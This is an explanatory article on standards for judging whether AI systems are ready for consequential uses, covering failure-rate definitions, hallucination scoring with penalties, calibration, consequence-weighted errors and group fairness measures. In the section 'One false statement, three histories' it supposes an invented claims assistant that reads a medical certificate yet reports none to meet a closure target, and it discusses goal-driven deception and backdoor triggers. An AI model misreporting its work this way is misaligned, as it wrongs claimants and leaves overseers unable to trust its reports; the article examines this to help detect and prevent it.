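# Standards for judging whether AI systems are ready for consequential deployment

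## What it means to judge an AI system ready

Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, banks use them to score borrowers, and public agencies use them to sort claims for benefits. Before an organisation uses such a system, someone has to decide whether it is good enough for the task. This decision, called a readiness judgement, can be to allow the use, forbid it, or allow it only under certain conditions.

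Whether an AI system is ready depends on the task as well as the system. A language model may be ready to draft letters that a clerk reads before posting, because the clerk will catch most mistakes and the rest will do little harm. The same model may not be ready to decide whether the person receiving the letter gets any money. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses an ISO definition under which validation means objective evidence that something meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application", so a model can be validated only for a particular use.

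### Consequential tasks

A consequential task is one whose result materially affects a person's health, safety, rights, income or access to services. The usual fields are employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and government services. Colorado's new statute on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, lists all seven, and the EU's AI Act covers many of them.

Whether an AI deployment is consequential depends not only on its field but also on how much the system's output influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A tool that books hospital rooms, for example, works in health care without deciding anyone's treatment. The US drug regulator, the FDA, rates both factors in its draft guidance for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), calling them "model influence" and "decision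 consequence". In one of its hypothetical cases, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone picks which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another case, a model inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence is again high because a wrong fill can lead to a wrong dose, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch independently, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the overall risk to medium. The guidance doesn't cover using AI to draft paperwork for the regulator, provided this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or study results.

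A task stays on the list even if a human signs off at the end, because a recommendation that people usually follow has a great deal of influence, whoever signs. Summaries are a harder case. Many rules treat them as clerical work, but a summary that leaves out one document can lead to an application being refused, just as a recommendation to refuse it can.

### What counts as the system

An AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, data and the people who check its work. There is strong evidence for including these people, even though a developer can't test them in advance.

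In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer.

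These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so nobody should quote that gap as current. But an official who approved a public health adviser because of the 94.9% figure would have relied on a test that gave the model a perfect description of the case, which members of the public would not provide.

The organisation around the system can also fail. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two tools in a large public education system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Both looked technically promising but stalled before reaching wide use. For the photographic tool, getting approval and access to collect data in more schools took over six additional months. Both tools also depended on referral pathways,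 because flagging a child does little good if there is nobody to send the child to. Two projects can't show how common such problems are, but a readiness judgement about the model alone would have missed what stalled these systems.

### An invented example: the claims assistant

In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, 80,000 from people in group A and 20,000 from people in group B. The groups might differ in language, ethnicity or something else; for most purposes it doesn't matter which. An AI system, the claims assistant, reads each file, recommends approval or refusal and gives a short written reason. A caseworker signs every decision.

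The task is consequential because a wrong refusal takes away income. How much influence the assistant has depends on how carefully caseworkers check each file before signing. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 100,000 checks a year take nearly 17,000 hours, the full working time of about ten people. An agency that employs three caseworkers for the job has a signature on every decision but very little review. Legara and colleagues list this among their failure modes, saying that human review becomes "nominal" without enough qualified reviewers.

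### The steps of the judgement

Judging readiness involves defining the task, defining and measuring failure, asking whether the measurement carries over to real use, comparing it with a threshold, deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring what happens afterwards. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a voluntary framework that NIST is now revising, covers the same steps and says that its actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence. In practice, people return to earlier steps, for example to revisit the definition of failure when a test reveals a new kind of error.

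Defining the task means writing down what the system will do and what else will feed into the decision. "Helps with claims" is too loose to test, but a tester can set up a trial of a system that "recommends approval or refusal on new claims, from the documents in the file, to a caseworker who can open the same file." This definition also excludes other uses, such as finding past overpayments, because evidence about new claims gives the agency little basis for judging them.

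Most systems can fail in several ways. The claims assistant can recommend refusing a valid claim, recommend approving an invalid one, or make the right recommendation for a false reason. Each kind of failure needs its own failure rate, which is the share of uses in which it occurs. A rate is close to useless without a definition of the failure it measures. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) points out that readers can rarely tell from a bare "11% hallucination rate" what the 11% is a share of, for whom or under which conditions.

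The claims assistant shows why those questions matter. An agency could divide its wrongful refusals by all claims, by all refusals, or by all the claims that deserved approval, and get three different rates from the same mistakes. "For whom" matters just as much. A 1% failure rate across all claims would mean 1,000 failures a year. If those failures were spread evenly, each group would have a 1% failure rate. If they all fell on group B, its rate would be 5% and group A's would be zero, but the overall rate would still be 1%.

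Measuring then means running the system on cases whose right outcome people have established independently, and counting how often it reaches that outcome. This is harder for benefit claims because the agency's past decisions contain mistakes, and an assistant that copied those mistakes would score well when tested against them. Some failures will be impossible to measure. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure, which at least keeps people from mistaking a gap in the testing for a good result.

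The agency wants to know how the system will perform on next year's claims, but a measured rate only describes how it performed in the test. NIST therefore asks for performance shown under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and for a record of how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. The test files might be tidier than the real ones, or follow last year's rules. Caseworkers in a trial may also check more carefully because they know someone is watching.

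The threshold is the failure rate or score at which the decision about deployment changes. It depends on how heavily the people responsible weigh one kind of error against another, so it can't be determined from the model alone. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that weighing can matter. It revisits an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which recognised only 48% of emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other cases to hospital. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at ranking cases by urgency. When the researchers told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no rise in needless referrals.

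That is only part of the explanation. Even at the same false-alarm rate, the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probability estimates implied, and the researchers could not reproduce its exact configuration. Their cut-off is also meant for classifying individual patients, not for deciding whether a whole system is ready to deploy. Someone still has to weigh missed cases against false alarms in both decisions, and if nobody does so openly, the model's default determines the balance. Yamin and colleagues found that those defaults varied widely between models.

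It is better to fix the threshold before the results come in, because a team that has spent a year on a system will find it easy to argue that whatever failure rate it sees is acceptable. NIST includes setting risk tolerances in the "map" part of its framework, which most users would work through before they measure anything.

A readiness decision can have more than two outcomes. Legara and colleagues use four grades: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, and ready for broader deployment. They also separate problems that must stop a deployment from problems that only limit its scope or call for closer tracking. For example, unclear legal authority to share the data might stop the claims assistant, while a shortage of trained caseworkers might limit it to one office.

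After that the agency has to keep monitoring the system, because claims, rules and models all change. NIST's framework calls for monitoring in use, channels for appeal, and assigned responsibility for switching off a system that departs from its intended use. Appeals are a natural source of evidence about the claims assistant, but they reveal wrongful refusals only among people who know how to appeal, and they reveal few wrongful approvals because hardly anyone appeals against one.

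### One false statement, three histories

Suppose the claims assistant recommends refusing a claim and gives the reason "No medical certificate on file", but the claimant sent one. The reason is false, and a caseworker can't tell from reading it why it is false.

Perhaps the certificate went to a hospital portal that the assistant cannot search. The model wrote that no certificate was on file, when it had only failed to find one in the places it looked. This is false information, and nothing suggests that it served any aim. The agency can connect the portal, or have the assistant pass a file to a person whenever a document seems to be missing. Until it does one of these, the caseworker's signature offers little protection, because a caseworker who opens the same file finds the same gap.

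Alternatively, the certificate was in the file and the assistant misread it. Suppose such misreadings happen more often to group B, whose members tend to use clinics with forms that were rare in the model's training data. The agency then has a social bias problem, meaning a systematic difference in treatment or error between social groups that the task does not justify. A careful caseworker will correct this error but won't see the pattern, which appears only when someone counts errors separately among the 80,000 claims and the 20,000. Connecting another database would not help. The agency needs more of those forms in the training and test data, and probably human readers for them in the meantime.

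A worse possibility is that the assistant read the certificate correctly, recorded the doctor's name and the date in its processing log, and still reported that there was no certificate. This could happen if the agency had set a target for files closed per day, because refusing a file for missing papers is the fastest way to close it. Such a report is deceptive behaviour, which means output that leads people to false beliefs although the system has information that contradicts them, or output that conceals what the system did. Better data would not help, since the assistant already had the correct information. The agency would have to remove the target and check the assistant's reports against records that the assistant does not control.

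Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *From Hallucination to Scheming* with the example of a chatbot that tells a user there is "strong clinical evidence" for an anxiety supplement. The model may lack accurate information. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. The output is the same in all three cases. Shi and colleagues call all of them "deception", including hallucination, and rank them by how much a goal drives the output, but they too conclude that the remedies differ. Changes to training signals and better-calibrated confidence help when no goal is involved, but when there is a goal, developers have to constrain the objective itself.

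The categories overlap, so a failure filed under one heading may also belong under another. Missing documents may be more common in group B, for example, and a system that misreports under pressure may do so mostly on one group's files. It can also be hard to establish that a system "had" a fact in the relevant sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a known falsehood as a case where the model believes one thing and asserts the opposite. It points out that a model trained to answer wrongly whenever a trigger appears may know that its answer is false, or may have learned to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. Similarly, a certificate in the log proves that the text reached the model, but not that the model took the certificate to be valid.

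Finding the cause is worth the effort because it changes what a reviewer can rely on. If the assistant didn't search the portal, the caseworker can ask where it looked and get a somewhat useful reply, though models also get such accounts wrong by accident. If the cause was misreading that mainly affects group B, the assistant's overall accuracy figure may be correct but still mislead anyone handling a group B claim. If the assistant misreported a document it had read correctly, its account of where it looked is also suspect, as are the reasons it gives on other files and any score it earned in a test where misreporting brought no advantage.

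## Measuring false information

False information is an untrue statement that a system presents as true, whatever the cause. If nothing suggests that the statement served an aim, it counts as a hallucination. A tester can count false statements before working out whether the model had the information needed to avoid them.

To measure false information, a tester picks questions like those the system will face, establishes the right answers, and marks each response as right, wrong or abstained. A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The choices made at each step can change the result substantially. Two groups that tested chatbots on American voters' questions before the November 2026 elections made different choices.

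### Choosing the questions

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people commonly type. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, consulted current and former election officials, who know which rules confuse voters. They then wrote fifteen questions for each of ten states. Seven were the same in every state, and eight concerned the state's own rules.

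The ten states weren't typical, because the researchers picked them partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies, where a chatbot is most likely to be out of date. That helps to find weaknesses, but it makes the results a poor estimate of the national failure rate. An agency testing the claims assistant would want a random sample of recent files to estimate the rate, plus a separate set of awkward files, such as those with certificates in unusual formats. It would report the two results separately, because a combined rate wouldn't be accurate for either set.

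De la Fuente and colleagues also ran each question only once per model and language. A model's answer to the same question can vary between runs, so small gaps between models in this test are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Establishing the truth

In June 2026, before marking anything, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote a full answer to each question from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending legal changes. Some of those answers may have been wrong by November.

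Experts sometimes disagree about the correct answer. The emergency test that Yamin and colleagues revisited had left out 384 of its 960 cases because physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency department. If you picked one emergency and one non-emergency at random from the other 576, the leading models would give the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers counted the disputed cases as emergencies and added some textbook ones, that fell to between 88% and 94%. Removing disputed cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than actual practice, which still includes such patients.

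### Marking the answers

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete, and about 12% were outdated or wrong. The researchers describe the 12% as the answers that could meaningfully mislead a voter. But their marking scheme defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so by that definition the failure rate is closer to 29%.

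Gardner reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. So the two groups found similar rates of outdated or wrong answers but used quite different standards for calling an answer "misleading".

The differences between products were larger. Gardner reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In the institute's June test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 61% and 66%.

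These figures may not describe what voters saw. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may not include the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer apps. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. That helps voters who follow the link, but testers have to decide in advance how to mark an answer that gives a wrong deadline and a link to the county website.

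Abstentions also need careful measurement. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting answers were "a refusal, an error or no answer", against 14% for the same questions in English. Combining these outcomes hides the difference between a chatbot that refers a voter to the election office, which is useful, and one that crashes.

The marking can also be wrong. The institute used a language model to mark answers to questions built around false claims, and a check of 5% of the answers put its accuracy between 92% and 100%. That is good enough to compare weak systems but not to certify a strong one. If a marker fails 5% of the answers that should pass and passes 5% of those that should fail, a system with a true failure rate of 2% will appear to fail almost 7% of the time.

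### Facts, documents and sources

A false statement can conflict with the world, with a document the model was given, or with the published record. The claims assistant could make all three mistakes in one letter. It might state a residence rule that the benefit doesn't have, and the tester would need the current rules to catch it. It might say that a medical certificate covers four weeks when it covers six, which anyone with the file can check. Or it might cite a tribunal ruling that doesn't exist. To check a citation, someone has to look up the ruling and, if it is real, read it to see whether it supports the refusal.

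*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from models that are now old. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. When three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each invented a different title.

Access to a search engine might well have fixed the dissertation title, but it would not help a model count letters. A newer DeepSeek model solved that problem by spelling the word out step by step. A developer would learn little about what to fix from a single hallucination rate covering both kinds of error. Real citations also don't show that an answer is correct. In the institute's voting test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited very different numbers and kinds of sources but did about equally well. The researchers found no clear link between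 what a model cited and whether it was right.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. An answer of "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues argue is one reason hallucinations persist.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, you can't work out someone's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once in the text, the paper's result implies that a model fresh from this stage will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the text it learned from, which tends to be true after this kind of training.

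A finished product need not hallucinate. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could use the second stage of training, in which they refine the model's behaviour, to teach it to admit ignorance. But they also want good benchmark scores, and under right-or-wrong marking, admitting ignorance always scores zero, so a guess with even a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

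### Penalising wrong answers

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes taking points off for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores minus t/(1−t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

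p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The average score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and a model that is 80% sure loses one point.

The choice between rules can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models on the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
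|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 600 | −1,000 |
| B | 680 | 20 | 300 | 68% | 660 | 500 |

Model A's accuracy is 12 percentage points higher than Model B's. At t = 0.9, however, A earns 800 points and loses 1,800 for its 200 errors, for a net score of −1,000, while B earns 680 and loses 180, for a net score of 500.

If B is model A with an instruction to abstain when unsure, then on the 300 questions that B skipped, A must have got 120 right and 180 wrong. A's accuracy score includes the 120 correct answers but doesn't measure the harm done by the 180 wrong ones. A was right on only 40% of these questions, so answering them was worthwhile only if t was below 0.4.

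Abstentions still take staff time, though. If the claims assistant passed on 30% of its 100,000 yearly claims, and each took a caseworker ten minutes, that would be 5,000 hours of work, or roughly three full-time people. An agency can include this in the score by subtracting a small penalty c for each abstention. Answering then has the higher expected score when p is above t − c(1 − t). With t = 0.9 and a penalty of half a point, the threshold for answering drops from 90% to 85%.

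Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold, t, in the instructions so that the model can adjust how cautious it is. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but call this impractical because harm varies with the application and the users. That objection is fair for a public benchmark but much weaker for an agency testing one system for one job, which ought to have some idea of how much harm a wrong refusal does.

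### Calibration

A model can only abstain sensibly if it can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The usual comparison is with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

To compute it, a tester asks for a confidence figure with every answer, groups the answers by that figure, and compares each group's confidence with its results. An invented model might produce this:

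| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |

Weighting each gap by the group's share of answers gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.5 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The average does not show that the model is overconfident when it sounds sure and about right when it sounds doubtful.

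A low calibration error isn't enough on its own. This model got 780 of its 1,000 answers right, so its error would have been zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 78%, but those identical scores would have been useless to a caseworker deciding which files to check.

A model can also rank patients well but give poorly calibrated probabilities, as most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested did. One workaround is to have clinicians review a sample of local cases and then choose the cut-off that gives the best results on them, regardless of the probability the model assigns to it. This cut-off needs periodic checking because it fails if the relation between the model's probabilities and the real risk shifts.

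Later training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less calibrated afterwards. A developer's figures for an early version of a model are therefore weak evidence about the version on sale. Kalai and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require the model to state probabilities. The tester runs the same questions at several values of the confidence threshold t, then checks whether the model abstains more as t rises and whether its remaining answers are right often enough to justify giving them.

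### Weighting errors by consequence

The penalty is still the same for every wrong answer, however harmful. In the institute's voting test, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, which was a day late. A voter who believed it would have lost their vote, a far more serious harm than the annoyance of getting the wrong phone number for the county office.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, developed one way to deal with this for air traffic control. They gave eight models 500 instructions from controllers to pilots and asked them to extract the required action and its details, such as the aircraft's callsign, altitude, runway and any condition like "after passing RIVER". F1, the usual score for this sort of task, treats every detail alike. The researchers instead derived weights from a survey of 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India.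 Callsign, runway and altitude got a weight of 1, radio frequency got 0.4, and the name of the control unit to contact got 0.2.

Weighting the details is not enough if their scores are then averaged. If the instruction is to descend to flight level 240 and the model extracts 250, the weighted average is still 0.68 because the model got the other details right. The researchers therefore preferred a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the details' scores together so that one serious error sharply lowers the score for the whole instruction. The altitude error then scores 0.02. Confusing "Singapore ground" with "Singapore tower", a less serious mistake, scores 0.92 on the weighted average and 0.39 on the geometric mean.

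GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models without extra help, scored 0.74 on F1, 0.77 on the weighted average and 0.54 on the multiplied score. The multiplied score is lower partly because its formula is harsher, so the gap alone doesn't prove that F1 was misleading. Controllers' acceptability ratings of 200 model outputs are better evidence, because they had a correlation of 0.68 with the multiplied score and only 0.44 with F1. GPT-5.4 got every action and every required detail right in 44% of instructions, which may be the easiest figure to understand for someone deciding whether to use the model.

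Chang and colleagues also tested whether models could judge "readbacks", in which pilots repeat an instruction to confirm it. They built 1,000 readbacks, 700 of them with errors. GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a readback was accurate 79% of the time, and Qwen-plus 78%. But GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 459 cases, compared with 49 for Qwen-plus. That is about two thirds of the 700 faulty readbacks, the only ones whose danger could be underrated. Choosing between the models on accuracy alone would therefore have slightly favored the one that underrated danger far more often.

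Adding aviation rules and worked examples to the instructions cut GPT-4o-mini's figure from 459 to 49, so each result describes the model with a particular set of instructions. The benchmark contains equal numbers of each type of readback, so an airport can't use its rates to estimate how often such errors would occur in live traffic. The researchers say that even the improved scores are far from good enough for real air traffic control.

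### Missed and needless alarms

Many high-stakes tasks require a yes-or-no answer, and the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Making a model that advises on medical emergencies more cautious reduces missed emergencies but usually adds needless trips to hospital. A single pair of error rates therefore describes the model at only one of its possible settings.

Yamin and colleagues use a standard rule to link the setting to the harm from each kind of error. The adviser should send a patient to hospital when the probability of an emergency exceeds the harm of a needless trip divided by the combined harm of a needless trip and a missed emergency. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

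Which system looks better can depend on how heavily a missed emergency is weighted against a needless trip. ChatGPT Health's 48% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate mean roughly 33 misses among the 64 clear emergencies and 51 needless trips among the 512 other cases. The newer models in the study, at their default settings, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. A hypothetical system with the worst rate in each range would miss 4 emergencies and cause 143 needless trips. If both mistakes count equally, ChatGPT Health does better, with a total of 84 against 147. If a missed emergency counts five times as much, the hypothetical system does better, with 163 against 216. The ranking changes when a missed emergency counts a little over three times as much as a needless trip.

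For this reason, Yamin and colleagues want evaluators to report the whole trade-off curve, which shows the share of emergencies caught and the rate of false alarms at every threshold. A hospital could then choose the threshold that suits its priorities. Their own curves use 576 cases, but these provide less evidence than 576 separate stories would, because the original test wrote each story in sixteen versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The 64 clear emergencies therefore appear to come from only four stories, and misjudging one of them could make a model look much worse than it is.

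A good curve also doesn't guarantee that a system will operate at the chosen point on it. When the researchers told models how to weigh the two mistakes, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than asked, and GPT-5-mini with little or no reasoning hardly changed. A hospital using a model like that would do better to take the model's probability estimates and apply the threshold itself.

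## Measuring social bias and its amplification

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, so testers have to measure social bias separately. They can find a difference between groups mostly by counting, and most of the disagreement is about how much of the difference the task justifies.

### Reproducing a gap and enlarging it

An AI system trained on past decisions will usually learn the group differences in them. It may simply reproduce a difference, or it may enlarge it, which researchers call bias amplification. A simple measure is:

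amplification = gap in the system's output − gap in the reference data

Suppose the claims assistant recommends refusing 30% of claims from group A and 50% of claims from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Whether it has enlarged anything depends on the reference:

| Reference | Group A | Group B | Gap | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the old files used for training | 25% | 50% | 25 points | −5 points |
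| Refusals by caseworkers last year | 32% | 44% | 12 points | +8 points |
| Invalid claims in a random sample that experts re-examined | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0 points |

A developer may prefer the training files as the reference because they show what training did to the gap. Last year's decisions matter more to claimants because they show how the assistant would change people's chances. The re-examined sample covers the whole population of claims and comes closest to what the task justifies, but it costs the most. Even this reference isn't neutral, because the agency may have caused group B to send in more invalid claims by never translating its eligibility rules.

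The measure goes back to a study of models that label what people are doing in photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared the gender balance in a model's labels with that in its training data. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs but 84% of the people the trained model labelled as cooking in new ones, an amplification of 18 percentage points. Amplification averaged about 5 points across 212 activities, and about 7 points for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people.

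Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the model's predictions to keep gender ratios close to those in the training data. This reduced the average amplification in this task by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even if the adjustment had worked perfectly, women would still have been 66% of the cooks. The method would likewise preserve the 25-point gap in the old files if it were used on the claims assistant.

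Training can enlarge a gap because guessing the most common answer is often the best way to be accurate. If caseworkers refused 55% of group B's unclear claims, and nothing in the files shows which ones, a model is most accurate if it refuses all of them. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), using an image classifier that judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. They tilted the training labels 3 points towards "sad". The model had a 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise correct, but answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random. An agency should therefore check how consistently its caseworkers decided similar files before it trains a model on those decisions.

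### Comparing groups directly

Other measures compare the groups with each other and need no earlier data. The simplest is the ratio of the groups' selection rates, where a selection rate is the share of a group that gets the job, loan or benefit. This ratio doesn't account for who was qualified or entitled.

A tester who knows the right outcome for each case can compare error rates across groups instead. For the claims assistant, these are false refusals as a share of valid claims and false approvals as a share of invalid claims. The tester can also check whether a score or recommendation means the same thing in each group. If 80% of the refusals recommended for group A are correct, a caseworker would want to know whether the same is true for group B.

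Employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so they often can't use the error measures. This makes selection rates attractive in hiring, despite their faults.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate in employment as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer's screening tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the tool fails this rule of thumb.

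Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove that a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully. The employer can still argue that the tool measures something the job requires, and the gap may be due to chance. If 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women advance, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, but one more woman would raise it to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. With 2,000 applicants of each sex, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after federal agencies introduced the rule, showed that it can often lead to large statistical errors in both directions.

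Passing the four-fifths test also proves little. A tool that advances 97% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects 3% of the first group and 20% of the second. Under the regulation, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

The rule is an even weaker guide for building a model. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that courts use such statistical tests to decide whether an existing practice deserves further scrutiny, while developers use them as targets to optimise. A developer could raise the ratio to 0.81 by advancing a few more women at random, which would not make the tool better at recognising qualified women.

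The rule may not keep its official status for long. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027, though according to the National Law Review this would not bind other agencies. Auditors can keep calculating the ratio as a quick first check, whatever the rule's official status.

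### Why the measures conflict

A system usually can't satisfy all of these measures at once. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk labels were correct about equally often for both groups.

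Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings follow from each other when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, the rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

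For the claims assistant, a "positive" is a recommendation to refuse a claim. The base rate (p) is the share of claims that are invalid. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended refusals that are correct. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of invalid claims that the assistant approves, and the false positive rate is the share of valid claims that it refuses.

Suppose 30% of group A's claims and 50% of group B's are invalid, as in the re-examined sample above. Suppose also that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups. For every 1,000 claims from each group, the results are:

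| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims | 300 | 500 |
| Invalid claims refused | 240 | 400 |
| Valid claims | 700 | 500 |
| Valid claims refused | 60 | 100 |
| Share of refusals that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of invalid claims approved (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of valid claims refused | 8.6% | 20% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the groups' refusal rates differ by as much as their rates of invalid claims, so amplification measured against that sample is zero. Yet a person with a valid claim is more than twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

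The agency could require a false refusal rate of 8.6% in both groups, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If refusals still had to be correct 80% of the time in both groups, the assistant would have to approve about 66% of group B's invalid claims, against 20% of group A's. If the assistant still had to catch 80% of the invalid claims in both groups, its refusals would have to be correct about 90% of the time for group B and 80% for group A. The assistant might not be accurate enough to achieve this. Setting a different cut-off for each group can shift errors from one kind to the other, but anti-discrimination law may forbid it.

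Whoever sets a standard therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most for the task and how large a gap to tolerate in the others. For benefit claims, there is a good case for prioritizing equal rates of false refusal, because false refusals deny income to people entitled to it. Equal reliability is more useful to a caseworker deciding how far to trust a recommendation. A standard that only requires the system to be "fair" lets the developer report whichever measure looks best.

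Greater accuracy reduces the harm the choice can cause. If 98% of refusals were correct in both groups, the false refusal rate would fall to 0.7% in group A and 1.6% in group B. Group B's rate would still be 2.3 times group A's, but far fewer people would lose money they were owed.

A developer may also have several models to choose from. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) discusses how models with similar overall accuracy can make their mistakes on different people, and cites proposals that firms search among such models for one that discriminates less. Before an agency accepts that a gap is unavoidable without losing accuracy, it should ask which alternatives the developer tried.

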